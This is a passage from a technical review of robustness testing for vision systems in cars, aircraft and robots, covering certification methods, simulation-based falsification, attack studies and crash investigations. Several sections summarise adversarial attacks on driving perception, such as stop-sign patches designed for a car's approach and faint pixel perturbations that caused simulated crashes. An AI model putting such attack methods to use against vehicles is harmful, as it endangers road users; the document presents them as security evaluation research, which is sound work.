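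Suppose the noise changes the brightness of each copy by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.1, and 95 per cent of the copies get the right label. A real change in brightness shifts the whole bell curve to one side. In the worst case, all the errors lie on that side, and the right label keeps its majority until the shift reaches 1.645 standard deviations. The majority label therefore stays correct for any brightness change below 0.16, provided no pixel reaches black or white.

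The argument requires that two changes in a row equal a single change of the same kind. This holds for brightness shifts but only approximately for rotations, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 makes it slightly blurrier than rotating it once by 30. A proof for rotation therefore also has to bound the interpolation error. *TSS* (2020) develops different smoothing strategies for different transformations within one framework.

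Smoothing has two drawbacks. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, and it holds only with high confidence, because the 95 per cent is estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues, who work towards runway detection for landing aircraft, rejected smoothing for the second reason. Engstrom and colleagues used a similar vote without a proof, and it raised the worst-case accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network from 71 to 82 per cent.

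### Certificates from text prompts

Weather, style and shape have no simple formula like the one for brightness. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, define such changes with words. CLIP turns both images and texts into lists of several hundred numbers, scaled to length one, and labels an image with the class whose text lies closest in direction. Two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", span a plane in this space. The method then works as follows:

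1. Split the image's list z into a part that lies in the plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it.
2. Turn the part in the plane by an angle φ towards the second prompt and leave the remainder alone. With e₁ and e₂ as perpendicular directions of length one in the plane, the result is r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.
3. Compute the lead of one class over another, which always has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C.
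4. Solve for the angles at which a lead is zero. Between them, the label cannot change.

For one picture of gyoza, the label stays the same for 77 per cent of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa". The calculation of this point is exact and needs no training images of triangular dumplings.

It is exact only for the rotated list of numbers, and a real photograph of a triangular gyoza may map to a different point. Yang and colleagues allow for this with a misalignment budget δ, an assumed upper limit on the distance between a matching image and text. A label is certified at an angle only if its lead over each rival exceeds δ times the distance between the label's class text and the rival's. The label then holds for every point within δ of the calculated one.

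Yang and colleagues tested a range of budgets δ on ImageNet images, with changes in colour, style, texture and background. As δ grew, the certified share of the path shrank, but the observed share, measured by sampling random points within δ, stayed high. They conclude that the bound is conservative but reliable.

Another explanation for the gap is that the bound covers the worst case, while sampling reflects the average case. For small budgets the bound is nearly exact, because a displacement aimed at the rival class reduces the predicted class's lead by almost the full amount the bound allows. A random displacement in several hundred dimensions has only about 4 per cent of its length in that direction, so sampling rarely comes near the worst point. High observed invariance is therefore weak evidence that the uncertified stretches are safe.

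Nobody has measured the right budget, and it may be too large to be useful. The lead cannot exceed the distance between the two class texts, so a budget of 1 or more makes certification impossible. A distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5, and matching images and captions in CLIP are usually less similar than that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when images and texts lie far apart.

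They also compared the calculated paths with sequences of real photographs, using the share of each path on which the label stays the same. For the viewpoint of cars, the two shares differed by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 31.7 for an older method that blends two images. For the viewpoint of aircraft, the difference was 26.8 points. Several other differences were zero, but this can happen because the label never changed on either path. The comparison is not fully independent, since the same kind of model put the photographs in order.

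### The variation behind the proof

A certificate's usefulness depends on how well it models the real variation. Rotating a flat picture closely matches the effect of a camera rolling about its optical axis, except at the corners, so DeepG's proofs are relevant to a banking aircraft. They do not cover a camera that moves sideways, and the brightness formula does not include shadows or glare. Each proof also applies to only one photograph, so certified accuracy on a test set is still an estimate of how the network will do on new photographs.

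A certificate does at least specify which changes it covers, which training on varied scenes does not. An engineer who reads "rotations of up to 10 degrees, with bilinear interpolation" can compare that range with how far the camera will tilt in service, and can see that fog is not included. This advantage is clear for rotation and brightness, whose parameters anyone can measure. It is weaker for changes produced by a learned generator or a text prompt, because the covered set is then specified only as a range of numbers inside a model, and an engineer cannot tell which real scenes those numbers include.

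## Closed-loop simulation of vehicles and robots

Certificates and accuracy figures describe a network's outputs on single images, but a vehicle acts on a stream of outputs, and each action changes what its camera sees next. Closed-loop simulation reproduces this cycle: the renderer draws an image, the network interprets it, a controller steers or brakes, a vehicle model computes the new position, and the renderer draws the next image from there.

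In this cycle, a misclassification often has no effect. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and must stop at least 2 metres short of it. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 27 metres away. If the obstacle comes into view at 60 metres, the car can travel for another 1.65 seconds before it must brake. At 20 images per second, the network can misclassify 33 images in a row and the car can still stop in time.

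Most security research on self-driving measures errors in individual components but not their effect on driving. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences, covers 63 works, of which 90.5 per cent measured effects on a component such as the object detector and only 25.4 per cent measured effects on driving.

### Compositional falsification

Falsification is a search for conditions under which a system violates a requirement. Dreossi and colleagues called their version compositional because it analyses the vehicle and the network separately and then combines the results. For their emergency-braking system, the requirement was the 2-metre rule. The steps below apply the method to the car described above, in tests that last five seconds:

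1. Assume a perfect classifier and find the starting conditions in which the system meets the requirement. The car brakes at once, so it is safe from any starting distance of 27 metres or more.
2. Assume a classifier that is always wrong and do the same. The car never brakes and covers 100 metres, so it is safe only from 102 metres or more.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The remainder, from 27 to 102 metres, is the region of uncertainty. Below it, even a perfect network can't prevent a violation, and above it, no network error can cause one.
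4. Search this region for images that the real network misclassifies. Dreossi and colleagues spread their sample points evenly over distance, sideways position and brightness.
5. Return each misclassification to the simulation of the whole vehicle and check whether it leads to a violation. If it does not, update the region and continue.

The procedure ends when it finds a violation, proves that none exists, or exhausts its computing budget. The first three steps need no images, so they take little compute.

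Two errors by the Inception-v3 network illustrate the difference. In one image, the network misclassified a car that was too far away to be a hazard. In the other, it misclassified a nearer car driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that the error could lead the vehicle to break the 2-metre rule. Dreossi and colleagues wrote only that this could "potentially" happen, and a single misclassified image would rarely be enough to cause it.

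The two extreme classifiers suit a braking system because the error that matters for the rule is a missed obstacle. A steering network has no single "always wrong" answer because its estimate can be off by any amount in either direction, and alternating errors might do more harm than constant ones.

### Retraining a braking system

Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network on road images with and without cows, and connected it to the brakes of a car in a driving simulator. The network was 95 per cent accurate on test images, but when they varied the obstacle's orientation, sideways position and colour, they still found settings in which the car hit it. They then tried to use the failures they found to repair the braking system.

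They then added misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network with two different loss functions. Both retrained networks reached about 92 per cent accuracy on validation images, but neither prevented the collision when the obstacle was in an adversarial position.

The retrained versions hit the obstacle at a lower speed because they detected it earlier. Dreossi and colleagues gave no speeds, but the benefit can be large. The car in the earlier example hits the obstacle at 12.6 metres per second if it starts braking 15 metres away, and at 8.9 metres per second, with half the kinetic energy, if it starts 20 metres away. Both collisions count as the same violation under the 2-metre rule, so a test should also record how serious each violation is.

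They also found that a loss function that ignored low-confidence errors raised accuracy on the counterexamples to as much as 89 per cent. At that setting, however, accuracy on the original test images was 50 per cent, the same as guessing between two classes. The average log loss was 0.70, about what a network gets by assigning each answer a probability of one half. The network had probably learned very little, so its score on the counterexamples is poor evidence of a better detector.

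### An aircraft that steers by camera

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway, a task much like lane keeping. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A handwritten controller then steers using these estimates. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator.

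They described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. In an example from Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, one line places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side, and default rules align it with the road. The runway program varied six scene parameters:

- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
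- the type of cloud, from clear to stormy
- the amount of rain
- the starting point along the runway, up to 2,000 metres from one end
- the starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres
- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off

The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It met this requirement in 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. These figures average over a deliberately wide range of conditions, so they overstate how often the system would fail in ordinary taxiing.

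Plotting the results against each parameter revealed three problems. The system did badly in dim early-morning light. It veered off the runway when it started between 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, although the runway was bright and easy to see.

Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the image shortly after noon and is much fainter under clouds. When they repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. To check whether the network or the controller was at fault, they reran the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

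The shadow test changes only an irrelevant shadow and leaves the runway alone, which is enough to attribute the failure to the shadow. But it can't show whether the network had learned to use dark edges as a cue or had seen too few shadows. Retraining on images from all times of day removed the problem, which fits either explanation. A pixel-perturbation test with a budget of 8/255 would almost certainly have missed the problem, because a strong shadow darkens concrete by much more than 8 levels.

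The first three retrained networks in the table used training sets of the same size as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New scenes from an evenly spread Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| New scenes with more from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

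Most of the improvement came from random variety rather than from concentrating on known failures. Adding scenes from the intersection improved performance there but worsened it on the rest of the runway. Even at the intersection, the aircraft still strayed by several metres.

Adding failures to an existing training set was even less successful. Fremont and colleagues took the network with an 82 per cent success rate and trained it further with 20 per cent more images. Random scenes raised its success rate to 85 per cent, scenes drawn from a learned distribution of failures left it at 82, and intersection scenes lowered it to 73. These results give little support to the 2018 proposal to train on the failures that a search finds. Fremont and colleagues also contrasted their realistic failures with pixel-level adversarial examples, but they ran no pixel attack, so the study doesn't show which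 would have done more harm.

### Learned attacks on cars and drones

Random sampling was enough to expose TaxiNet's failures, but it can make a less fragile system look safe. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) attacked a driving agent in CARLA, an open-source city traffic simulator, by varying the weather and the height and pitch of the car's camera. The search ran 1,000 random settings, kept the 100 with the worst driving scores, and trained a generative network to produce similar ones. Later rounds added the network's output to the pool. A setting counted as a failure if the agent completed three or fewer of five trips.

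They also attacked a drone-racing agent by moving three to five points that define the course's curve. A course counted as a failure if the drone passed at most 70 per cent of the gates.

| Task | Failures with random settings | Failures with learned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Car, driving straight | 8% | 100% |
| Car, one turn | 18% | 100% |
| Car, route between two random points | 48% | 100% |
| Drone, course with three points | 22% | 86% |
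| Drone, course with four points | 30% | 98% |
| Drone, course with five points | 16% | 92% |

The attack on the car varied only three parameters and didn't need a sophisticated method, since a standard regression model fitted to the random runs also produced failures every time. Slight changes in camera height and pitch had the most effect, and weather had the least.

Against the drone, the attack produced very sharp turns, except on courses defined by only three points. Three points can't define a sharp turn, so the attack placed the gates close together instead. The corresponding parameter for a car would be road curvature. Fremont and colleagues replaced the aircraft's perception with true positions, but Hamdi and colleagues did not do this for the drone. Some of the courses may have been too tight for the controller, so the failures are weaker evidence about perception than they appear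 from the figures.

### Stop-sign patches and braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often successful attacks on a detector lead to a traffic violation. They printed full-size signs for three published attacks that use patterns to hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4 and recorded how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then simulated a driving system with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and dropped detections at random at those rates.

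| Detector and attack | Average share of frames missed | Stop-sign violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

None of the attacks that succeeded at the component level caused a system-level failure. They worked mainly at long range, where the car doesn't yet need to brake. At 30 mph, it needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames under the SIB attack.

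The tracker continues to follow an object when the detector misses it. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, it drops the object only after six consecutive misses. If each miss is independent, the chance of six in a row at that detection rate is less than one in a million.

The highest figure in the table is also misleading, because YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the nine bands, it missed the sign in 66.4 per cent of frames without the pattern and 71.2 per cent with it, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

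Such patterns may still be harmful despite the zeros, because dropping frames independently makes long runs of misses rarer than they would be if a pattern that fools the detector in one frame also tends to fool it in the next. The result also depends on how hard the vehicle brakes. At 35 mph with gentle braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another driving system. With hard braking, it caused none under either setting.

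An attacker can also design the pattern to account for the vehicle's motion. Wang and colleagues optimised it only for distances between where the detector can first find the sign and where the car must brake. They also gave more weight to small images of the sign, because the sign looks small for most of the car's approach. At 35 mph, the violation rate with YOLOv5 rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The average increase across the detectors and speeds they tested was about 70 percentage points.

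Even without this redesign, an existing attack using a T-shirt with a printed pattern led to collisions with pedestrians in about 47 per cent of runs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack on steering in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

### Norm-bounded attacks on driving agents

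Patches can change pixels by any amount within their area, but *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests perturbations that change each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 brightness levels (an ℓ∞ limit). The attack adds faint traces of objects that aren't there, and it needs no access to the network. The paper tests it in CARLA against two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, altering only the camera images.

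The driving score is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for every violation. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light.

When every frame was attacked, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 23.4 at the smaller budget and 5.4 at the larger one. Given the penalty factors, a score of 23.4 on a completed route implies two collisions with vehicles and one with a fixed object. Interfuser, which has a separate safety controller, scored 74.2 without an attack, 70 at the smaller budget and 50 at the larger.

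The seemingly mild decline in Interfuser's scores doesn't show how its behaviour changed. Without an attack, it committed no violations and lost points only because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Under attack, it finished the route, but a score of 70 means it ran a red light, and a score of 50 means it hit a pedestrian.

The study used a single 1.1-kilometre route, and the results are erratic. At the smaller budget, attacking every fourth frame reduced Transfuser's score to 1.1, well below its score when every frame was attacked. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but the results show that pixel changes within a standard budget can cause crashes. Seshia and colleagues argue that pixel robustness is unnecessary where errors never reach the system level. Their argument holds for the original stop-sign patterns under moderately hard braking, but not for these agents.

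### Robot arms under seven kinds of change

The driving studies attacked either the scene or the pixels. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same robot policies against both kinds of change. These policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The tests were based on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as picking up a can and putting it in a basket.

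Fei and colleagues varied the camera, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction and the noise in the image. The table gives success rates for four of the ten policies.

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Different lighting | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
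| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 25.3% |

Testing π0 only with image noise would have missed its two most serious weaknesses. Across all ten policies, success fell by an average of 62 points when the camera moved, 60 when the starting pose changed and 40 with noise. But UniVLA lost 70 points with noise and only 45 with a new starting pose.

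The noise consists of random distortions, such as jitter and blur, that were not optimised against the policies, so these figures don't measure how the policies would cope with a pixel attack. Random noise does make the comparison fairer in one respect, because the scene changes are also an average-case test. But the two kinds of change have no common scale. Fei and colleagues called the changes modest, yet the camera could move up to twice as far away or rotate around the scene by up to 75 degrees. Milder camera moves or heavier noise could have narrowed the gap.

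In 2,000 trials for each pair of changes, OpenVLA-OFT consistently had a lower success rate than it would have had if the two changes had independent effects. For example, if one change leaves 80 per cent of the original success rate and another leaves 60 per cent, independent effects would leave 48 per cent.

Protecting a policy against noise also does little to protect it against other changes. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) tested BYOVLA, which finds the image regions a policy is sensitive to and paints over them. BYOVLA raised π0's success rate by 7.3 points under Gaussian noise and 22.3 points with dead pixels, but by only 4.0 points on average across all visual corruptions. It made no measurable difference under changes to the instruction, the environment or the arm's movements.

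### Memorised positions and habits

Fei and colleagues split the layout test in two to find out what the policies had learned. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely affected five of the policies, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target object sharply reduced their success. Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorised where the target usually is instead of learning to recognise it.

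Another possible explanation is that the policy sees the moved object but fails to reach it, because training never showed the arm movement that the new position requires. A second experiment by Fei and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots still tended to reach for the soup. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. These policies had learned to repeat a familiar action in a familiar scene, which works only when the scene still calls for that action.

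Tests on a real robot arm show a similar spurious link more clearly. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two skill-object pairs, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana backwards, with 16 demonstrations of each. They then swapped the pairs and asked the policies to rotate the banana.

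The policy π0.5, a successor of π0, usually went to the banana but moved it backwards. Its score fell from 95.8 per cent on the original pairs to 38.2 per cent on the swapped ones. One of the three points in the score was for touching the correct object, and this accounted for most of the remaining score. The policy could therefore recognise the object, but it had been able to ignore the verb in training because the object always predicted the skill.

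### Camera position in newer policies

Tsagkas and colleagues designed a policy, w²VLA, that receives the object's location and the required skill separately. It scored 91.7 per cent on the swapped pairs. On LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded in 88.6 per cent of the original tasks. Image noise lowered that success rate by 0.5 points, but moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points.

In these tests the simulator supplied the object's location in the image, so poor recognition can't explain this collapse. The policy had learned to convert that location into an arm movement, and the conversion is valid only for the camera position used in training. This setup probably also accounts for part of the policy's resistance to noise, since image noise can't corrupt a location supplied by the simulator.

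Large-scale training has reduced the problem. Tsagkas and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeds in 96.9 per cent of the original tasks, compared with 94.2 per cent for π0. The respective rates are 72.0 and 15.8 per cent with a moved camera, 76.6 and 6.6 per cent with a new starting pose, and 86.7 and 79.4 per cent with noise. Scene changes still lower π0.5's success rate more than noise does, but the gap is far smaller than for π0.

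Success with a moved camera depends heavily on how far the camera moves, which the average doesn't show. In a separate test, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *AnyCamVLA* that π0.5 succeeded in 92.4 per cent of tasks after small shifts of the main camera and 45.0 per cent after large ones, of up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees. The model was even more sensitive to shifts of the robot's wrist camera, where a movement of 3 centimetres could halve the success rate.

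Training on more varied views is one remedy. When Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but its success rate with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

Heo and colleagues left the policy unchanged and corrected its input. A second network redraws each image from the training camera's viewpoint, fast enough for live control. With this correction, π0.5 succeeded in 94.5 per cent of tasks on average and in 92.5 per cent even after large camera shifts. Fine-tuning the policy on many viewpoints averaged 87.2 per cent. The policy could evidently still do the tasks and had failed because of the unfamiliar view. The correction requires the positions of both the training camera and the current one, so an unnoticed knock to the camera would still cause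 failures.

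## Physical tests and failures of deployed systems

A failure in simulation may not recur on a real road, because every simulator simplifies the world. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured how often simulated failures recurred with a real car. They built a 3D copy of a test site in California and ran the Apollo driving software in the copy and in a Lincoln sedan at the real site. This version of Apollo, from January 2019, detected obstacles with neural networks that processed laser scans instead of camera images.

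### From the simulator to the test track

In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. Three scene parameters varied: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so an unsafe run with the pedestrian in front of the car was a near miss or a collision. At the side, 2.5 metres between centres leaves a gap of about a metre and a half.

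About 2 per cent of 1,294 randomly chosen simulations were unsafe. The researchers ran seven cases several times each on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

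The simulated failures therefore recurred in five of the eight runs (62.5 per cent), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. If the simulator had no predictive value, the probability that at least five of the six unsafe runs would be among those eight would be less than 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that repeated runs of the same case are independent, which they may not be. With only eight runs, the true recurrence rate could also be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent.

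Failures did not always recur, partly because repeated runs of the same case varied so much. In one of the two unsafe cases, the closest distance ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 metres. One possible cause is that the platform could not start automatically, so a person started it when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues list other possible causes, including GPS errors in the car's starting position, sparser laser scans in the simulator, and timing differences between the two computers.

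To see how much the imprecise start mattered, they put the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator and ran each simulation five times. They measured the largest deviation between paths, counting a metre of displacement the same as a second of delay. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 units, while repeated runs of the same simulation differed by 1 to 4, so the dummy's timing was only part of the problem. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model a slight uphill slope.

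Replaying the track recordings suggested a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. Four had planning faults, in which Apollo alternated between giving way to the pedestrian and driving on. One had a prediction fault, because Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only one had a perception fault, in which Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and this led to the collision.

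The experiment shows that a search over scene parameters can find failures that also happen with a real vehicle. It provides little evidence about camera networks in fog or low sun, because it varied only the pedestrian's movements. Track evidence is scarce because collecting it takes many people and a lot of time. Here, eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs.

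### Printed patches and a moving camera

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a road sign has a similar problem, because the patch must keep working as the camera moves. *AdvScene* tested such patches on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. For each object, the researchers designed a patch that made a vision transformer give a chosen wrong label in a single view. They printed the patch, attached it to the object and photographed the object from many positions. For comparison, they inserted the same patch into a 3D reconstruction of the scene and rendered the scene from the same positions.

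The attack succeeded in 45.26 per cent of the photographs and 45.96 per cent of the renders. When the researchers used the simpler method of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it onto the image, the attack succeeded 51.72 per cent of the time. The table shows success rates for five of the eight combinations of distance and viewing angle.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Photographs | 3D renders | Flat overlay |
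|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |

At close range and a steep angle, the real patch almost never worked. The 3D render predicted this correctly, but the flat overlay predicted success in 60 per cent of views. A steep angle alone doesn't defeat a patch, since the attack succeeded in two-thirds of the photographs taken at similar angles from 1 to 3 metres away.

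The overall rates for photographs and renders agree closely partly because errors cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the renders overstated the attack's success by 15 to 17 percentage points, and the flat overlay was closer to the photographs. This is the range that matters for driving, since a car has to start braking well before it reaches a sign. *AdvScene* treats the renders as reliable only at short and medium distances.

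The researchers then used the same method to test patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They rendered 2,457 views of each scene by varying nine quantities, such as the camera's distance, direction and zoom. For each quantity, they used 91 values and rendered three slightly different versions of each value. Some driving scenes included partly hidden signs, but they did not vary occlusion separately.

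The results are curves for each quantity rather than one overall success rate. Success was generally highest near the view for which the patch was designed and fell as the camera moved away or turned. In the driving scenes it fell faster, and more steeply in some directions than in others, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. *AdvScene* concludes that success in a single view often overstates the threat. The photographs support this for the classifier, but the researchers did not test physical patches on the two detectors used in the driving scenes. Most signs in those scenes were probably more than 3 metres from the camera, and if the renders overstate success there too, real patches would be even less effective than the curves suggest.

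How well a patch works as the camera moves depends on how the attacker designs it. Patches optimised for one fixed image almost never worked from other views. Optimising them on randomly rotated, scaled and tilted copies made them work from a much wider range of views, but using copies with only blur and noise added had almost no benefit. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a harmless attack on stop signs became dangerous when the pattern was designed for the car's whole approach.

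Penalising the patch's ℓ2 norm made little difference to the range of views in which it worked. The geometry of the scene mattered much more than the size of the pixel change. A norm-bounded perturbation of the whole image is even harder to produce from the roadside, because an attacker would have to control the light reaching every part of the camera.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crash investigations provide evidence about failures that no one caused deliberately. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). This driver-assistance system steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and uses only cameras to perceive the road.

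NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the agency's investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The reported conditions included sun glare and airborne material such as dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect that the cameras' performance had deteriorated or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

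In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents. According to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026), the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. In July it sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, with answers due by 12 August. The investigation appeared to still be open in early December 2026.

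NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the July letter, defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately, which is narrower than a failure to see in fog. A camera system that works badly in fog can still be safe if it detects the problem early enough for the driver to take over. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a warning one second before a crash is too late. It leaves 30 metres, but a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly.

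Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated systems.

These crashes are good evidence that ordinary scene changes can make a deployed perception system fail, but much weaker evidence that the system relied on spurious features, because glare and dust can also hide a vehicle from the camera altogether. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and NHTSA has asked for records related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

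Some of the data NHTSA requested could help distinguish failures caused by missing information from those caused by too few training examples. NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of the warning system. Neither answer would reveal a spurious feature, because finding one would require a controlled test like the background swaps. Tesla can request confidential treatment for its answers, so outsiders may never see them.

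### Perception faults and planning faults

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. Investigators had enough data to separate faults in perception from faults in planning. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the vehicle detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. These were perception faults, caused by an unusual but natural scene.

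The vehicle had detected an obstacle in time to stop, so the perception faults alone did not make the crash inevitable. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, which made her path harder to predict. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver, who should have intervened, was looking at a phone.

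Later cases are harder to classify as perception failures. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A perception system could easily miss an unusual object like a thin chain across a road. But the same collision would happen if the system detected the chain correctly and the planner treated it as harmless.

The same ambiguity affects driver-assistance systems, where either a missed detection or a failure to brake for a detected vehicle can cause a crash into a stopped vehicle. NHTSA opened an investigation into the driving software openpilot after it was linked to five such crashes, which killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

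Driverless cars can also fail at emergency scenes. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. A car that blocks a fire engine may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it but had no suitable plan for moving aside.

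### Why crash records contain scene failures and not pixel attacks

None of the official investigations described here attributes a crash to a deliberate pixel-level perturbation. No investigator appears to have publicly blamed one for any other crash either, but this is less certain because the public record is incomplete. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings show* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in federal records limit what outsiders can learn about individual crashes. NHTSA believes Tesla may also have under-reported relevant crashes because of limitations in how the company labelled and analysed its data.

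Scene failures would dominate these records even if pixel attacks were far more dangerous, because cars drive through fog and glare every day. Suppose a car crashes once in a million miles in clear weather and ten times as often in fog, and one mile in 100 is foggy. Suppose an attacker also targets one mile in a billion and always causes a crash. Fog would then cause 90 times as many extra crashes as attacks, although a mile under attack would be 100,000 times as dangerous as a mile in fog. A crash count depends on both how often a condition occurs and how much harm it does, so it can't show which kind of change a network handles worse.

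NHTSA's Tesla investigation covers only crashes in reduced visibility, so all nine involve a scene change by definition. They can't show what share of all FSD crashes poor visibility causes. NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help calculate overall crash rates. But it did not ask for mileage in fog or glare, which is needed to calculate how much those conditions raise the risk.

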